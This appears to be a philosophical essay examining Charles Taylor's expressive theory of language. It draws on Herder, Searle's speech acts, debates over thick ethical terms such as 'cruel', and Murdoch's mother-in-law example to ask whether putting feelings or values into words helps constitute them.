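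Smith says that the Romantics took the work of art as their model of meaning because expressive language can "make possible its own content". A map of a harbour, by contrast, shows a shape that existed before anyone drew it, and another map can replace it if both are accurate. Smith argues that the Romantics were not turning against reason or science. Herder had prepared the way by claiming that the musical form of a poem is part of its meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the limerick, whose metre and rhymes suggest something comic and bawdy whatever the words are. A prose summary can keep all of a limerick's facts but lose this part of its meaning.

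The composer's taste may not fully explain how she finished the movement. A sceptic will say that it does, because she already had settled preferences and rejected phrases until one satisfied them. This is hard to refute, since taste plays some part on any account. But she might have finished the movement differently and been equally sure that it was what she had been after. If so, her initial preferences did not settle the result, and "finding what she wanted" describes only part of what happened.

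The model also applies to less of language than some Romantics hoped. A person who says that the train leaves at six is not completing anything, and a listener needs only the time. Music is an awkward guide to language because, as Forster summarises Taylor's view, it can create new human meanings while leaving indefinite what they are about, whereas a sentence is usually about something in particular. The comparison therefore works best for poems and other speech in which the choice of words matters as much as the information.

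### Herder outside the treatise

Forster thinks that Taylor's heavy reliance on the treatise gives a lopsided picture of Herder, whose best ideas about language appear elsewhere. Mensch also traces them to short pieces from the mid-1760s. In these early writings, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Herder held that people can think only if they have a language, and can think only what they can express in it. This is a claim about the limits of thought. Some of his successors adopted the stronger view that thinking is simply talking to oneself.

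Herder also held that the meaning of a word is its usage, not an object or an idea in the speaker's mind. Forster regards this as the basis of Herder's best argument that thought depends on language. If having a concept means being able to use a word, nobody can have the concept before the word. Locke would have rejected the argument's premise, but it avoids his difficulty about private meanings, since two people can compare the occasions on which they use a word.

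Herder applied these views to translation. John Dryden had said that a translator should produce what the author would have written as a native speaker of the translator's language. Herder answered that Homer could not have written his poems in a modern language, because his thoughts depended on his Greek. He thought the translator should choose the nearest available word and use it wherever the original word occurs, even where it sounds strange, until readers pick up the foreign usage. Homer's *timē*, for example, is roughly "honour", but it also covers the compensation that someone owes for a wrong. A translator who followed Herder would write "honour" in both places. Readers would at first be puzzled by an honour that one man pays another in goods, then begin to see how standing and payment went together for Homer's heroes. The method makes little sense unless a word's meaning lies in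 how people use it.

These views fit Taylor's purposes better than the sheep example does. Holism follows from them more easily, because a usage includes the occasions on which speakers prefer one word to another. They also expose a weakness in the treatise, since a man who silently recognises a sheep twice has not yet established a usage. But they do not establish the constitutive claim, because people might need the word "cruel" to think about cruelty without the word helping to make cruelty what it is.

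Herder also changed his mind about animals. In the treatise he held that human beings differ from them in kind, but in the *Ideas* he argued for continuity between people and other animals, and between human language and animal signs. Taylor prefers the sharper contrast, although not all of his claims require it. Smith explains that Taylor also thinks people share with other animals a natural capacity to express feelings and desires in what they do, and that speech grew out of this capacity. One can therefore hold that a sense of the right word is new and still think that it developed from something earlier.

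### Right in what way?

Taylor uses a sense of rightness he found in Herder to argue that language is not mainly for describing things. But Herder's own example is a man describing a sheep. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Forster objects that Herder had exactly such descriptive cases in mind, and that it is hard not to treat them as the clearest cases of getting a word right. If they are, someone who thinks description is the core of language can accept everything Taylor says about rightness and concede very little.

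Taylor replies with a wider notion of rightness, in which a word can be right because it is true, but also because it evokes a mood, recreates a scene or carries a nuance of feeling. Smith counts "sorry" and "indignation" among the words that can be right in these wider ways. Truth is clearly not always enough, since a mourner who gives an accurate account of the dead man's debts at his funeral has still said the wrong thing.

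But these cases may not all be of the kind Taylor needs. "Indignation" seems to be right at least partly because it accurately describes what the man feels. And if "sorry" is right because it gets the friend talking again, then by Taylor's own test it would be a signal, like the pigeon's peck, which was right because it produced grain.

He has a better answer about "sorry" than about "indignation". An expensive present might also get the friend talking again, but she could still be waiting for an apology, and it is hard to describe what she is waiting for without mentioning anything people say to one another. So the rightness of "sorry" does depend on a purpose, but that purpose already involves language. Poetry is another good case for him. A poet may change "dark" to "dim" because "dim" is better in that line, without having a fact to get right or an effect in mind that she could describe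 apart from the line.

So some words are right in ways that are neither descriptive nor merely useful. Forster can accept this and still say that such cases are secondary, because the woman's "sorry" is an apology only if she made a promise and broke it, and her friend needs descriptive language to say so. Taylor holds that description also depends on these other uses of words, and that nobody could describe a broken promise without first having taken part in making and keeping promises. This is plausible for promises but much less so for sheep, since the man at the gate seems to need only a few animals and the words that tell them apart.

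## How can putting a feeling or concern into words change what it is?

A woman who has heard the same song from her hedge every spring learns from a neighbour that the bird is a blackcap. Learning the name doesn't change the song. In a 2017 reply to critics of *The Language Animal*, Taylor distinguished two "semantic logics". The blackcap example follows the simpler one, in which people notice something and then learn what to call it. In the other, finding a name for an experience alters the experience. Taylor's example is a person who feels indignation at the rich and realises that much of it is envy.

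Stolorow and Atwood (2018) write in *Language and the As-Structure of Experience* that, on this second logic, language helps to create what it names by letting it show up in experience as something. But letting a thing show up is not obviously the same as helping to create it. An astronomer who tells people where to point their binoculars lets a comet show up for them without helping to create it.

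### The teacher and his classmate

Suppose the person in Taylor's example is a teacher who has complained about the rich for years. He thinks they pay too little tax, and he believes he is angry on behalf of people who have less than he does. One evening an old classmate shows him round a new house. The teacher is furious all the way home, but he cannot say what the classmate, who has paid every tax he owes, has done wrong. Then he thinks of the word "envy" and can't get it out of his head.

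His feeling will probably change. While he called it indignation, he was ready to defend it and thought other people ought to share it, but he can't expect them to share his wish for a bigger house. He may be ashamed, or he may laugh at himself. He may also find that he is still somewhat angry because the tax rules really are unfair, and that this anger has nothing to do with his classmate.

The word "realises" is a problem for Taylor, because people can realise only what is already true. If the teacher realises that he is envious, he was already envious when he called the feeling indignation. Hobbes defined envy as grief at a competitor's success, joined with an effort to supplant or hinder him, and a man can meet that definition without knowing the word. The teacher's envy then seems to be like the blackcap, in that it was there before he noticed it, though he took longer to notice it.

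Long before 2017, Taylor argued in *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* that the way people interpret their own feelings is part of those feelings, so when they understand themselves more clearly, the feelings change too. He compared interpreting behaviour with interpreting a text. A scholar who interprets an obscure text replaces it with a clearer one, but someone who interprets behaviour does not ordinarily replace it with other behaviour. The teacher's position is stranger than either, because he is interpreting his own anger while he still feels it.

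On this view, the teacher's mistake was part of what he felt. He was proud of his anger and lost friends over it, which seldom happens when people recognise the feeling as envy. He had been envious all along, but he took his envy for a sense of justice, and once he sees this he cannot go back to feeling it that way. A sceptic will say that he had envy plus a false belief about it, and that only the belief has gone. Deciding between these descriptions requires a more exact account of what the word is supposed to have done.

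### Causing, revealing and being part of a feeling

In *What language does to feelings*, Colombetti (2009) distinguishes several things that people can do with language besides reporting a feeling. They can constitute, clarify or enhance it, and they can bring on new and often surprising experiences. For the dispute between Taylor and the designative theorists, the important question is whether words cause a change in a feeling, give access to one that was already there, or form part of what the feeling is.

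On the causal reading of the teacher's case, thinking of the word "envy" embarrasses him, and the embarrassment cools his anger. Evidence that something else could have had the same effect, such as a night's sleep or a rise in salary, would support this reading. A false description should also work if he believed it. If his wife had persuaded him that he was only tired, he might have calmed down just as fast. The effect could also outlast its cause, so he might forget the word by morning and still be calm.

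To support the access reading, we would instead need signs of envy from before he thought of the word. Perhaps he never minded the wealth of people he hadn't met, and was cheerful for a week after hearing that the classmate's firm was in trouble. If his wife had noticed this years ago, it would be odd to say that the word helped make him envious.

Finding the right words can be hard even when they only give access to something already there. In *The Language Animal*, Taylor describes someone who hears a piece of music and is sure it is a classical symphony, but cannot say why. With more thought, he might be able to say what made him sure. He would have learned something about the music and about his own ear, but the features he picked out were in the symphony from the start, and he was already responding to them. So the effort of finding a word, and the relief when it fits, do not show that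 the word created anything.

On the constitutive reading, the description that the teacher accepts is part of his state. Timing cannot establish this, because a cause might also act instantly. A better test is to remove the description. A headache caused by a slammed door can outlast the noise, but nothing can lose a part and remain exactly what it was. If the teacher stopped thinking that anyone had wronged anyone, he might still have a fast pulse and a tight jaw, but it would be hard to call this indignation.

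Only the constitutive reading conflicts with the view that a feeling is what it is independently of its name. A designative theorist can accept the other two readings. Hobbes knew that calling a man a coward will make him angry, and Locke thought that without the word *triumphus* nobody would have seen a Roman general's procession as one thing.

Writers can easily slide from saying that articulation gives people access to a meaning to saying that it helps constitute that meaning. Wolf (2018), in *C. Taylor, The language animal*, first explains articulation as making it possible to notice a feature of the world, but a few paragraphs later he writes that, for Taylor, human meanings do not exist before people articulate them. Taylor's own wording encourages this slide. In a passage he wrote with Hubert Dreyfus, which Stalmaszczyk quotes, people use language to bring new ways of talking, thinking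 and questioning into their repertory for the first time. However, a way of thinking about something could be new without the thing itself being any different.

### Shame, and the thought inside it

The constitutive reading therefore needs its own argument. Taylor gave one in *Self-interpreting animals*, an essay in his 1985 volume, as a series of claims that build on one another. The first is that some emotions include a view of the situation. A man is ashamed only if he takes something about himself to be shameful. If he is ashamed because of a story about himself and then learns that it was false, he may go on blushing, but he no longer has anything to be ashamed of.

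The man's view concerns what matters to him as a person, and Taylor thinks no neutral description can replace it. Grosso reports a related distinction from *The Language Animal*. A third-person account can replace what Taylor calls "life meanings", which are more biological and instrumental, but not human meanings. A physiologist could explain what water means to a thirsty horse without leaving out anything that matters to the horse, but she would need words such as "disgrace" to explain a disgraced judge's situation as fully.

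In this argument, language helps make the judge's shame the feeling it is. He understands what matters to him in terms he could not have without a language. These terms shape his view of what he has done, and that view is part of his shame.

Hobbes, who defined indignation partly by a belief, could agree with nearly all of this and still say that the word only names the result. Taylor has to show that the thought itself depends on language, which is much more plausible for some thoughts than for others. A small child who knows hardly any words seems to resent her brother for snatching her toy. It is harder to see how she could resent the rich for paying a smaller share of their income in tax than nurses do, because she would need the ideas of income, tax and a fair share.

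A description can be part of a feeling and still be wrong about it, as "indignation" partly was for the teacher. Similarly, two people's belief that they are friends is part of their friendship, and without it they would be something else, perhaps colleagues who get on well. Yet they could both be mistaken if neither would go to any trouble to help the other. The belief is only one part of a friendship and may not fit the rest. Feelings also depend on a person's body, history and inclinations, so a description can get much about them wrong.

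### Relations, feelings and standards

Wolf quotes a passage from *The Language Animal* in which Taylor says that language gives people new feelings, desires, goals and relationships, and adds a dimension of "strong value". The phrase recalls what Taylor elsewhere calls strong evaluation, in which people judge their desires as worthy or unworthy, not only as stronger or weaker. The constitutive reading fits social relations best. It fits feelings only in the limited way that the shame argument supports. It also fits moral standards, but helping to make a standard is easy to confuse with merely persuading people.

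Prospect's *How words shape our world* gives the example of extending the word "marriage" to same-sex couples, which changed what was possible. Two women could always have shared a house for forty years, but they could not have been married. Legislatures or courts also had to act, because a newspaper could not have got such couples a widow's pension just by calling them married. Still, it is hard to describe what the legislators brought about without using the word "married" or a substitute for it.

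New notions can change some relations between people without any new legislation. According to Forster's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Taylor's examples include the arrival of notions of "equality" in ancient Greek politics and of "identity" in modern debates about homosexual rights. Citizens who regard each other as equals can take offence when one of them claims a privilege, and the offence makes sense only because they understand themselves as equals. A historian who described which men voted and where they stood would miss the relation between them if she left out how they understood it.

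Feelings are a harder case because the body contributes so much to them and people have some of them before they can speak. The constitutive claim is most convincing for a feeling like the teacher's, which includes an elaborate thought about who owes what to whom. It hardly applies to sudden fright at a loud bang.

Taylor claims that a standard's power to move people depends partly on how they word it. This could be read as a purely causal claim, since a good slogan moves more people than a clumsy one, but wording can also help to put a standard in force. Before people had the phrase "informed consent" or any like it, a surgeon who operated without explaining the risks might have been high-handed, and his patient might have felt uneasy. Once they had the phrase, she could demand an explanation before she agreed, and he could fall short of a standard they both recognised. Being able to hold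 one another to a standard in this way is part of what it is for the standard to be in force among people. This leaves open whether the surgeon was already wronging his patients.

### The bikers

Taylor thinks that expression begins before words. In one of his examples, a group of bikers swagger, take their time and act tough, and so act out "macho" before anyone has the word for it. He calls this enactment. A boy who watches them can pick up the sense that toughness is admirable without hearing it stated, and he may start to walk like them.

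The next level is articulation in words, when somebody calls the bikers macho. The level above that is explanation, when people say why anyone should live like this or what is wrong with it. One biker might say that a man who gives way once will always have to give way, and his sister might answer that he is afraid of looking weak. Each level draws on the one below, since they could hardly argue about the macho style if nobody had ever acted it out.

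The bikers' swagger existed before the word "macho", just as the blackcap existed before the woman learned its name, so the example seems at first to support the designative theory. Taylor can answer that the swagger was already an expression, so the toughness did not exist apart from every expression of it. That is a fair defence of an expressive theory in the wide sense, but it means that expression does not require words. If the bikers could express toughness with their bodies, "macho" may only have given them access to a style they already had.

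The word "macho" does change what bikers can do afterwards. A biker who knows that people call his walk macho can exaggerate it as a joke, drop it when he visits his grandmother, or accuse a newcomer of faking it. Even if he changes nothing, he now walks that way knowing how others see it. Put most plainly, the word gave him access to his own style and so led him to new ones, such as the joking version, which he could not have had without some idea of what he was joking about. The constitutive claim is plausible for the joke but much less so for the original swagger.

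Wolf thinks that Taylor uses "language" too broadly. Because he includes feelings, gestures, rituals and music, he can fault almost any rival for leaving something out, and Wolf complains that some of Taylor's criticisms amount to saying that other philosophers "are not doing everything all at once". This breadth matters in the case of the bikers, because if enactment counts as language, it is nearly trivial that human meanings depend on language, and if it doesn't, Taylor has to show what words add for each meaning.

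Art has an uncertain place among the levels. Taylor calls what painters and composers do "portrayal", because a picture or a piece of music can present something without asserting anything about it. Portrayal makes new human meanings available, but it differs from bodily enactment, description and explanation. According to Forster, Taylor adds portrayal to the levels but describes the resulting order confusingly, and later wavers about whether art is essential. The uncertainty is understandable, because people without music would lack some human meanings but could presumably still shame and honour one another.

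### What exactly is Taylor denying?

Forster has two complaints about the argument as a whole, both about its target. The first is that "constitutive" is ambiguous. It can mean that language makes a thought possible, or that language helps to make what the thought is about. Forster contrasts the solar system, which nobody thinks language made, with democracy and moral badness, which language could at least plausibly have helped to make. Even if a person couldn't think about Jupiter's orbit without language, Jupiter would still go round the sun.

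Forster says that Herder and his successors usually held that all thought depends on language. One would expect Taylor to defend this claim and treat human meanings as a special case of it, but he gives it only a few pages and spends two long chapters on values and social relations. Forster calls this side-stepping the central issue. He considers a possible defence, that nature pushes all peoples towards much the same concepts of animals and colours, while concepts of honour or duty vary. He replies that even if nature did constrain people's concepts in this way, they might still need language to have any concepts.

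The complaint is serious because it affects the argument about shame. Taylor argues that a thought is part of the feeling and that the thought needs language, so language is part of what makes the feeling what it is. The second premise is an instance of the general thesis that thought needs language, which he treats so briefly. But he does not need the whole thesis. He could allow that a hunter can think about a deer without words, as long as nobody can think of himself as disgraced or cheated of his fair share without them.

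Stolorow and Atwood regret that Taylor accepts that people can use language designatively about a world of independent objects. They maintain that language always helps to constitute experience, even in the sciences. They may be right about experience, but a claim about how planets appear to astronomers is not a claim about planets, and Taylor's concession preserves that distinction. Also, if every word were constitutive in the same sense, there would be nothing special about "envy" to explain.

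Forster also complains that Taylor does not distinguish the enframing theory from descriptivism, the view that language is fundamentally for describing things. A philosopher could hold either view without the other, and Forster thinks that conflating them weakens Taylor's case.

If the constitutive reading of the teacher's case is right, it counts against the enframing theory, because his indignation was a state he could not have had without language. But it does not count against descriptivism. "This is envy" is a true description, so someone could hold that language is mainly for describing and that a few descriptions help to make what they describe. An apology counts against descriptivism, because saying "sorry" does more than describe. Yet a defender of the enframing theory can reply that the woman could have regretted what she did, and wanted her friend back, without any language. Taylor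 therefore needs both kinds of case, the first against the enframing theory and the second against descriptivism.

### Apologies and declarations

The philosopher Steven Davis (1988), in *Charles Taylor On Expression and Subject-Related Properties*, suggested that the theory of speech acts could take in much of what Taylor says about expression, without a new theory of meaning. Speech act theory studies what people do in saying things, such as promising, warning or ordering. Davis did not think his proposal went against Taylor, who had himself described language as a range of activities. But he also argued that Taylor had no good grounds for denying that there could be an objective science of expression, a denial that mattered to Taylor. Taylor (1988), in *Reply to de Sousa and Davis*, answered that his two critics had the issue almost right, and that he wanted only small amendments, which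 would make a big difference.

John Searle's theory is the best developed of this kind. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, he separates what a speech act is about from what the speaker does with it. "You will leave the room" and "Leave the room!" have the same content, but the first is a statement and the second an order. A statement is supposed to match the world, while an order or a promise is supposed to get the world to match it. In thanks, congratulations and apologies, which Searle calls expressives, the speaker takes the facts for granted and expresses an attitude to them. If I apologise for stepping on your foot, for example, I take it for granted that I stepped on it rather than informing you of it.

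Searle's last class, declarations, matters most here. In a declaration, a speaker makes something the case by representing it as the case, as when a chairman adjourns a meeting by saying that it is adjourned. Searle thinks people create money, property and marriage through acts with this structure. These acts give a person or object a status that its physical make-up alone could not give it, and the status brings rights and duties, which give people reasons to act regardless of what they want. This can happen without a ceremony. Colleagues who say they had better not decide anything until Sally arrives are already treating her as in charge, even though no rule gives her the post.

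This accounts for many of Taylor's cases. "Sorry" expresses regret for a broken promise that both people take for granted, and "I apologise" makes it true that the speaker has apologised. A registrar's words make a couple married because others accept that they do. An older man and a younger one could drift into their avuncular relation much as the colleagues drifted into treating Sally as the boss. None of this requires an unusual theory of what "sorry" or "married" means.

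Searle says that a tribe could have language without money or government, but not the reverse. He therefore agrees with Taylor that language helps to make social relations, which is where the constitutive claim is easiest to defend. But his account undermines the suggestion that only an expressive theory of meaning could explain this.

Searle's account also has gaps. Tsohatzidis, reviewing Searle's *Making the Social World*, points out that nobody can go on strike or spend money just by saying so, although strikes and payments are as institutional as marriages. He also finds a conflict between Searle's claim that a declaration makes something so just by representing it as so and his claim that no institutional fact exists unless a community accepts it. If "You have no right to enter" takes effect only when others accept it, then saying it is not enough. Searle also has to exempt language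 from his theory to avoid an infinite regress, because people would otherwise need a language in which to declare that they had one. Herder had made a similar complaint about Condillac's two children.

*Restructuring Searle's Making the Social World* (2013) raises a different objection, that Searle overestimates the role of language in institutions. This would also count against Taylor. If people can maintain a relation through their expectations of each other and their reactions when disappointed, with very little said, then the constitutive claim is weaker even for social relations. The avuncular pair may be an example, since they need not name what they are to each other.

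Speech acts are least helpful for understanding art and private feelings. Davis himself noticed part of the difficulty. Taylor treats music and painting as expressions, alongside speech and facial expressions, but a speaker can lie and a smile can mislead, and Davis asks how a symphony could lie. A person's description of his own feelings matters more, because the constitutive claim depends more heavily on it.

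On Searle's scheme, the teacher who says "This is envy" is making a statement, which is supposed to match something that exists independently of it. If he were making a declaration, he could not be wrong in the way he was wrong about his indignation. A chairman with the authority to adjourn a meeting adjourns it by saying so, and does not have to check whether it was already adjourned. The teacher has to check his word against what he felt, and on Taylor's view, accepting the word also helps settle what he goes on to feel. Neither a statement nor a declaration combines these two features. The teacher was also alone in his car when the word came to him, and may never have said it aloud. He does not need anyone's agreement, whereas a registrar cannot marry a couple if nobody accepts the registrar's authority.

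This is the best reply to the speech-act proposal, but a defender of ordinary semantics can answer that "envy" means what it always did, that the teacher came to believe it was true of him, and that the new belief changed his feeling or became part of it. On that account the belief alone explains the change, and the same change would have happened if he had reached the belief without words. Taylor has to deny that the teacher could have reached it that way. It would help to know whether anyone in the teacher's position has ever seen through his own sense of justice without having words for what he saw.

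## Are value words more expressive than other words?

Taylor's most convincing examples have been words such as "envy", "indignation" and "sorry", and he thinks this is because words for what matters to people differ from words for colours and animals. A visitor can learn the word "heron" if someone points at the bird. The Greek word *kalon* is much harder to teach. In one of Plato's dialogues the speakers apply it to a girl, a mare and a lyre, and Aristotle says that a brave man faces death for the sake of the *kalon*. A learner who had seen only the mare might think the word was about good looks. To understand what the mare has in common with the death, she would have to learn a good part of the Greek way of life, including what Greeks admired, what they were ashamed of, and why it mattered to a man that others saw him stand his ground.

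Translators have had the same trouble. The leading English versions of Aristotle's ethics use "fine" or "noble". Kraut argues in *An Aesthetic Reading of Aristotle’s Ethics* that "beautiful" would be better in some of the most important passages, and that Aristotle thought the beauty of acting well was one reason to do it. A reader who knows only "noble" could miss that reason.

The difference between learning "heron" and learning *kalon* is smaller than it seems. Someone who points at a heron could also mean "grey" or "standing still", and the visitor rules these out only because she already knows how people teach names. Students can also get a fair idea of *kalon* from books, without joining a Greek army. But those books have to describe how Greeks lived, whereas the visitor can learn "heron" without knowing anything about what the English admire.

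### Noble and base

Taylor connects words like *kalon* with strong evaluation, the judging of desires as worthy or unworthy. According to Meijer's *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* (2018), Taylor developed the idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's observation that people have desires about their desires. Meijer explains it with a day at the beach. Someone who chooses vanilla ice cream over strawberry is only weighing two desires, neither worthier than the other. If he sees a child drowning while he eats, he may still want to finish the ice cream, but he regards the wish to save the child as worthier, and he would not want to be a person who felt otherwise. He could also stop liking vanilla without being troubled by it, but if he woke up one day not caring whether people drowned, he would have reason to be frightened of himself.

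Taylor's words for such judgements come in pairs, such as "noble" and "base" or "profound" and "superficial", and he gives an argument for the pairing. If a soldier wants to hold his post and also wants his lunch, the desires conflict only in timing, and he can eat later. If he wants to run away but thinks that would be cowardly, no change in timing will let him run and also be brave. He rejects running because it would be cowardly, and he can't understand "cowardly" without some idea of courage. "Heron" has contrasts too, but a person can know herons very well without having heard of storks.

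It is less clear that the soldier needs words for this. A child who hides after hitting her little brother seems to sense that she has done something low, and Taylor himself thinks bikers can show what they admire by how they walk. The argument shows that strong evaluation needs contrasts, and words make contrasts much easier to keep in mind. A recruit who could only copy the men around him would have trouble telling courage from recklessness if the same men showed both.

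Taylor also says that these standards hold regardless of what a person wants. This is compatible with the claim that words help to make them. People made the rules of chess, for example, and those rules don't depend on what a player wants.

### An outsider and the word "cruel"

Philosophers have debated whether value words are special mainly by arguing about thick terms, which have a lot of descriptive content. "Cruel" is thick because people use it both to condemn an act and to describe it. Someone who hears only that a man did something "wrong" learns almost nothing about what he did, so that word is called thin. The British philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the label "thick" in 1985. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains, many thick terms depend on a particular culture. "Noble", for example, serves a purpose only where people care about honour.

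Suppose an outsider who has no idea what people have against cruelty tries to learn "cruel" by listing what they apply it to: a man who beats his donkey, a jailer who withholds water, and boys who pull the legs off a fly. He concludes that cruel acts are the ones that cause great suffering. *From Thick to Thin* (Elstein and Hurka, 2009) quotes two counterexamples from the American philosopher Hilary Putnam. Surgeons caused great pain before there were anaesthetics but were not normally being cruel, and someone could be extremely cruel without causing any obvious pain, by debauching a young person to keep her from fulfilling a great talent. The outsider can add both cases to his list, but he still can't tell from it whether a host is being cruel when he seats a guest beside the man who has just left her.

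The philosopher John McDowell built an argument on outsiders of this kind. If "cruel" were a neutral description with condemnation added, an outsider could learn the description alone and predict what people would call cruel. McDowell thinks the outsider could not do this without at least trying to make sense of the community's concern, though he need not share it. An anthropologist can learn a community's word for a virtue she doesn't admire, as long as she sees what its members admire in it. Williams and Taylor used the same argument, and Williams concluded that a person who wants to know what a thick term covers must grasp its "evaluative point".

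This argument is more persuasive about lists than about a perceptive outsider. People recognised water long before anyone knew its chemistry, and the outsider might likewise learn to recognise cruelty by some neutral likeness that nobody can state. To rule this out, McDowell's followers have to hold that no neutral likeness unites cruel acts, a claim the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "shapelessness". Nobody has managed to define cruelty in neutral terms, but this is only weak evidence for shapelessness, since people also struggle to define "chair".

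### Taking "cruel" apart

Some philosophers who split thick terms into a description and an evaluation have a moral reason for doing so. The philosopher Simon Blackburn's example is "cute", said of grown women. He thinks men who say it are admiring an infantile, unthreatening manner, and that nobody could criticise their admiration if it were inseparable from the manner. But a critic can say that some women do have that manner and that it is nothing to admire, without first settling what "cute" means.

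Elstein and Hurka concede that McDowell's argument works against the simplest way of splitting a word, in which the description alone settles what the word covers. They count Blackburn among the philosophers who split words this way, and then offer two better ways.

One analysis lets the description give only a general type. On this analysis, to call a distribution just is to say, roughly, that it is good because of something about how it distributes things, without specifying what. So when an egalitarian disagrees with someone who thinks people should get what they deserve, they are disagreeing about the same thing. Anyone who calls it "distributively just" to help a stranger is misusing the term, because helping a stranger isn't a distribution.

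For "cruel" they use the other way, which puts a second value word inside the description. Roughly, an act is cruel if it is bad because the agent causes some evil that he either wants for its own sake or doesn't care about. The surgeon is not cruel, because he doesn't want the pain and isn't indifferent to it. The person who ruins a young talent is cruel, if the loss of a talent is an evil. On this account, the outsider went wrong because he didn't know what the people around him regarded as evils, which he could learn without any special notion of cruelty.

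As it stands, the analysis covers too much. A thief who takes a tourist's phone causes an evil and doesn't care, but most people would sooner call him dishonest than cruel. Elstein and Hurka say they are offering only sketches, and they could combine their two methods by leaving open which evils and which sorts of indifference count. Jonathan Dancy, who denies that thick terms can be split into descriptive and evaluative parts, objects to gaps of this kind. He does not see how a word could have some descriptive meaning but not enough, since any amount could be the whole meaning of some other word. Elstein and Hurka seem right to answer that the descriptive part of "distributively just" does pick something out by itself, namely distributions, but that this is not what the whole term picks out.

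Elstein and Hurka treat "cruel" much as Locke treated "parricide", as a word that ties together ideas which people could have separately. But one of the ideas in "cruel" is that of an evil, which nobody can teach by pointing, the way the visitor's friend taught her "heron". Elstein and Hurka also accept McDowell's premise, the one Taylor most needs, that people can't settle what "cruel" covers without making some judgements of value. They deny, though, that these judgements require an idea of cruelty, because they think ideas of good and bad are enough.

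### A disappointing carnival

Pekka Väyrynen, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry on thick terms, thinks that the condemnation is not part of the meaning of "cruel". On his view, when people use the word, they nearly always share the assumption that cruel acts are bad. Hearers know that speakers assume this, so a remark about cruelty conveys disapproval without stating it.

Some of his evidence comes from people who reject the values behind a word. Someone who sees nothing good in sexual restraint as such won't want to say "Isolde is chaste", but she also won't want to say "Isolde isn't chaste" or ask whether Isolde is chaste. If the praise were part of what the first sentence states, it should disappear when someone denies the sentence or turns it into a question. Other evidence comes from unusual contexts. A woman can say that she enjoyed the carnival but it wasn't lewd, and that she hopes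 it will be lewd next year. She isn't contradicting herself, although people normally use "lewd" to condemn.

"Cruel" is like "chaste" in the first respect. A mother who asks whether a riding teacher is cruel to the horses assumes that cruelty would be bad, and so does a friend who tells her he isn't. A counterpart to the lewd carnival is harder to find. The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare imagined someone for whom the cruelty of an act was "just what made it such fun", but a person who talks like that may be enjoying the fact that cruelty is bad.

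It also sounds wrong to say that mocking an insecure person is cruel but not bad in any way for being cruel. Willemsen and Reuter's *Separability and the Effect of Valence* presented the first empirical study of whether the descriptive and evaluative parts of a thick term can be separated in ordinary use. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the experiments so far support philosophers' view that flat denials of this kind are odd. Väyrynen replies that there are less direct ways to withhold the evaluation, which nobody has yet tested as thoroughly. For example, a historian could write, "Whether or not cruelty is a fault in a general, Sulla was cruel," and readers would understand.

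If Väyrynen is right, we can learn much less about value from thick terms than McDowell and Williams hoped. Even so, the outsider might not manage with his list. Väyrynen accepts that even rough neutral paraphrases of thick terms are seldom available, and suggests that this may be because their application shifts with context. His distinction between what a word means and what people take for granted in using it also matters less to anyone who agrees with Herder that a word's meaning is its usage, since a learner then has to pick up the shared assumption about cruelty either way.

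A designative theorist will say that the distinction matters a great deal, because if the condemnation comes from the speakers, the word can simply label a kind of act that would exist whatever anyone thought of it. This is plausible for "lewd" and "chaste", but someone still has to say which kind of act "cruel" labels.

### The mother-in-law

These disputes are about whether a single word applies, but people often have several words to choose from, and the choice can matter morally. The novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch gave the best-known example in "The Idea of Perfection", an essay in *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970). Philosophy Break's *Iris Murdoch on the Morality of Attention, and the Hostile Mother-in-Law* reproduces the passage.

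In Murdoch's example, a mother-in-law, M, feels that her son has married beneath him. She thinks his wife, D, is good-hearted but vulgar, noisy and tiresomely juvenile, though M behaves beautifully and never lets her opinion show. Murdoch supposes that the couple have emigrated or that D has died, so that D can't do anything to change M's mind. M knows that she is old-fashioned, possibly snobbish and certainly jealous, and she decides to look again. Gradually she comes to see D as simple rather than vulgar, spontaneous rather than undignified, and youthful rather than juvenile.

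Murdoch was arguing against philosophers who thought morality consisted of choices and actions. In her example, M treats D no differently than before, and an observer would notice nothing, yet M seems to have done something morally worthwhile, largely by reconsidering her words for D.

Murdoch allowed that M might be deceiving herself, but in the case she had in mind M comes to see D more justly. This fits the Platonic moral realism that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch* attributes to her, on which goodness exists independently of anyone's opinion of it. There is a good case that M discovers something about D. If D is spontaneous, she was not calculating the effect of her jokes. M may also remember that D always stopped talking when someone shy wanted to speak, which she would not expect of someone who was merely noisy. In that case, M had been wrong about D from the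 start.

A sceptic will say that only M's attitude has changed, and that "vulgar" and "simple" describe the same plain manners, the first with disapproval and the second with liking. This doesn't explain why M had to look again, since a drink might have made her like D just as well. But it could explain part of the change. "Vulgar" is part of a way of ranking people's manners by class, and M might decide that D's manners were just as she had always thought and had never mattered. She would then have given up the ranking without learning anything new about D.

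On either account, D stays as she was. M is therefore unlike the teacher who realised that he was envious, because he was describing his own feeling. If M's new words help to make anything, it is her own regard for D. She looked down on D for being vulgar, and that particular feeling can hardly continue once she no longer thinks D is vulgar. The example gives Taylor some support, but not enough to show that value words help to make the people or acts they describe what they are.

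### *Helios* and the offside rule

Forster attacks the asymmetry by denying that descriptive words are as simple as Taylor supposes. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he disputes the idea that nature gives all peoples much the same everyday concepts. His example is *Helios*, the Greek name for the sun as a divine person. Every people has a word for the sun because nobody can miss it, but different peoples may think of it in very different ways. He makes a similar point about colour words, whose best examples can match across two languages even though the words cover different ranges of shades. Value words are not a special case if language shapes all concepts.

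*Helios* may be a better example for Taylor than for Forster, though. By pointing at the sky, someone can teach a foreigner which object the word refers to, but not that the object is a god whom people could honour or offend. Taylor thinks language helps to make this kind of meaning.

Forster's argument would be stronger with a word less connected with values, such as "planet". Ancient astronomers counted the sun and the moon as planets but not the earth, so a modern visitor would have to learn some of their astronomy to use their word correctly, and that astronomy need not involve honour or shame. Taylor therefore can't base his case on how much else a learner has to know. He can still say that words do not make planets, whereas nothing would be *kalon* if nobody had ever admired anything in the way Greeks did.

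A designative theorist can accept this and explain it differently. Marriages, debts and football matches also depend on what people say and do, yet few people would call "debt" an especially expressive word. Perhaps value words seem especially expressive only because so much of what they label is social.

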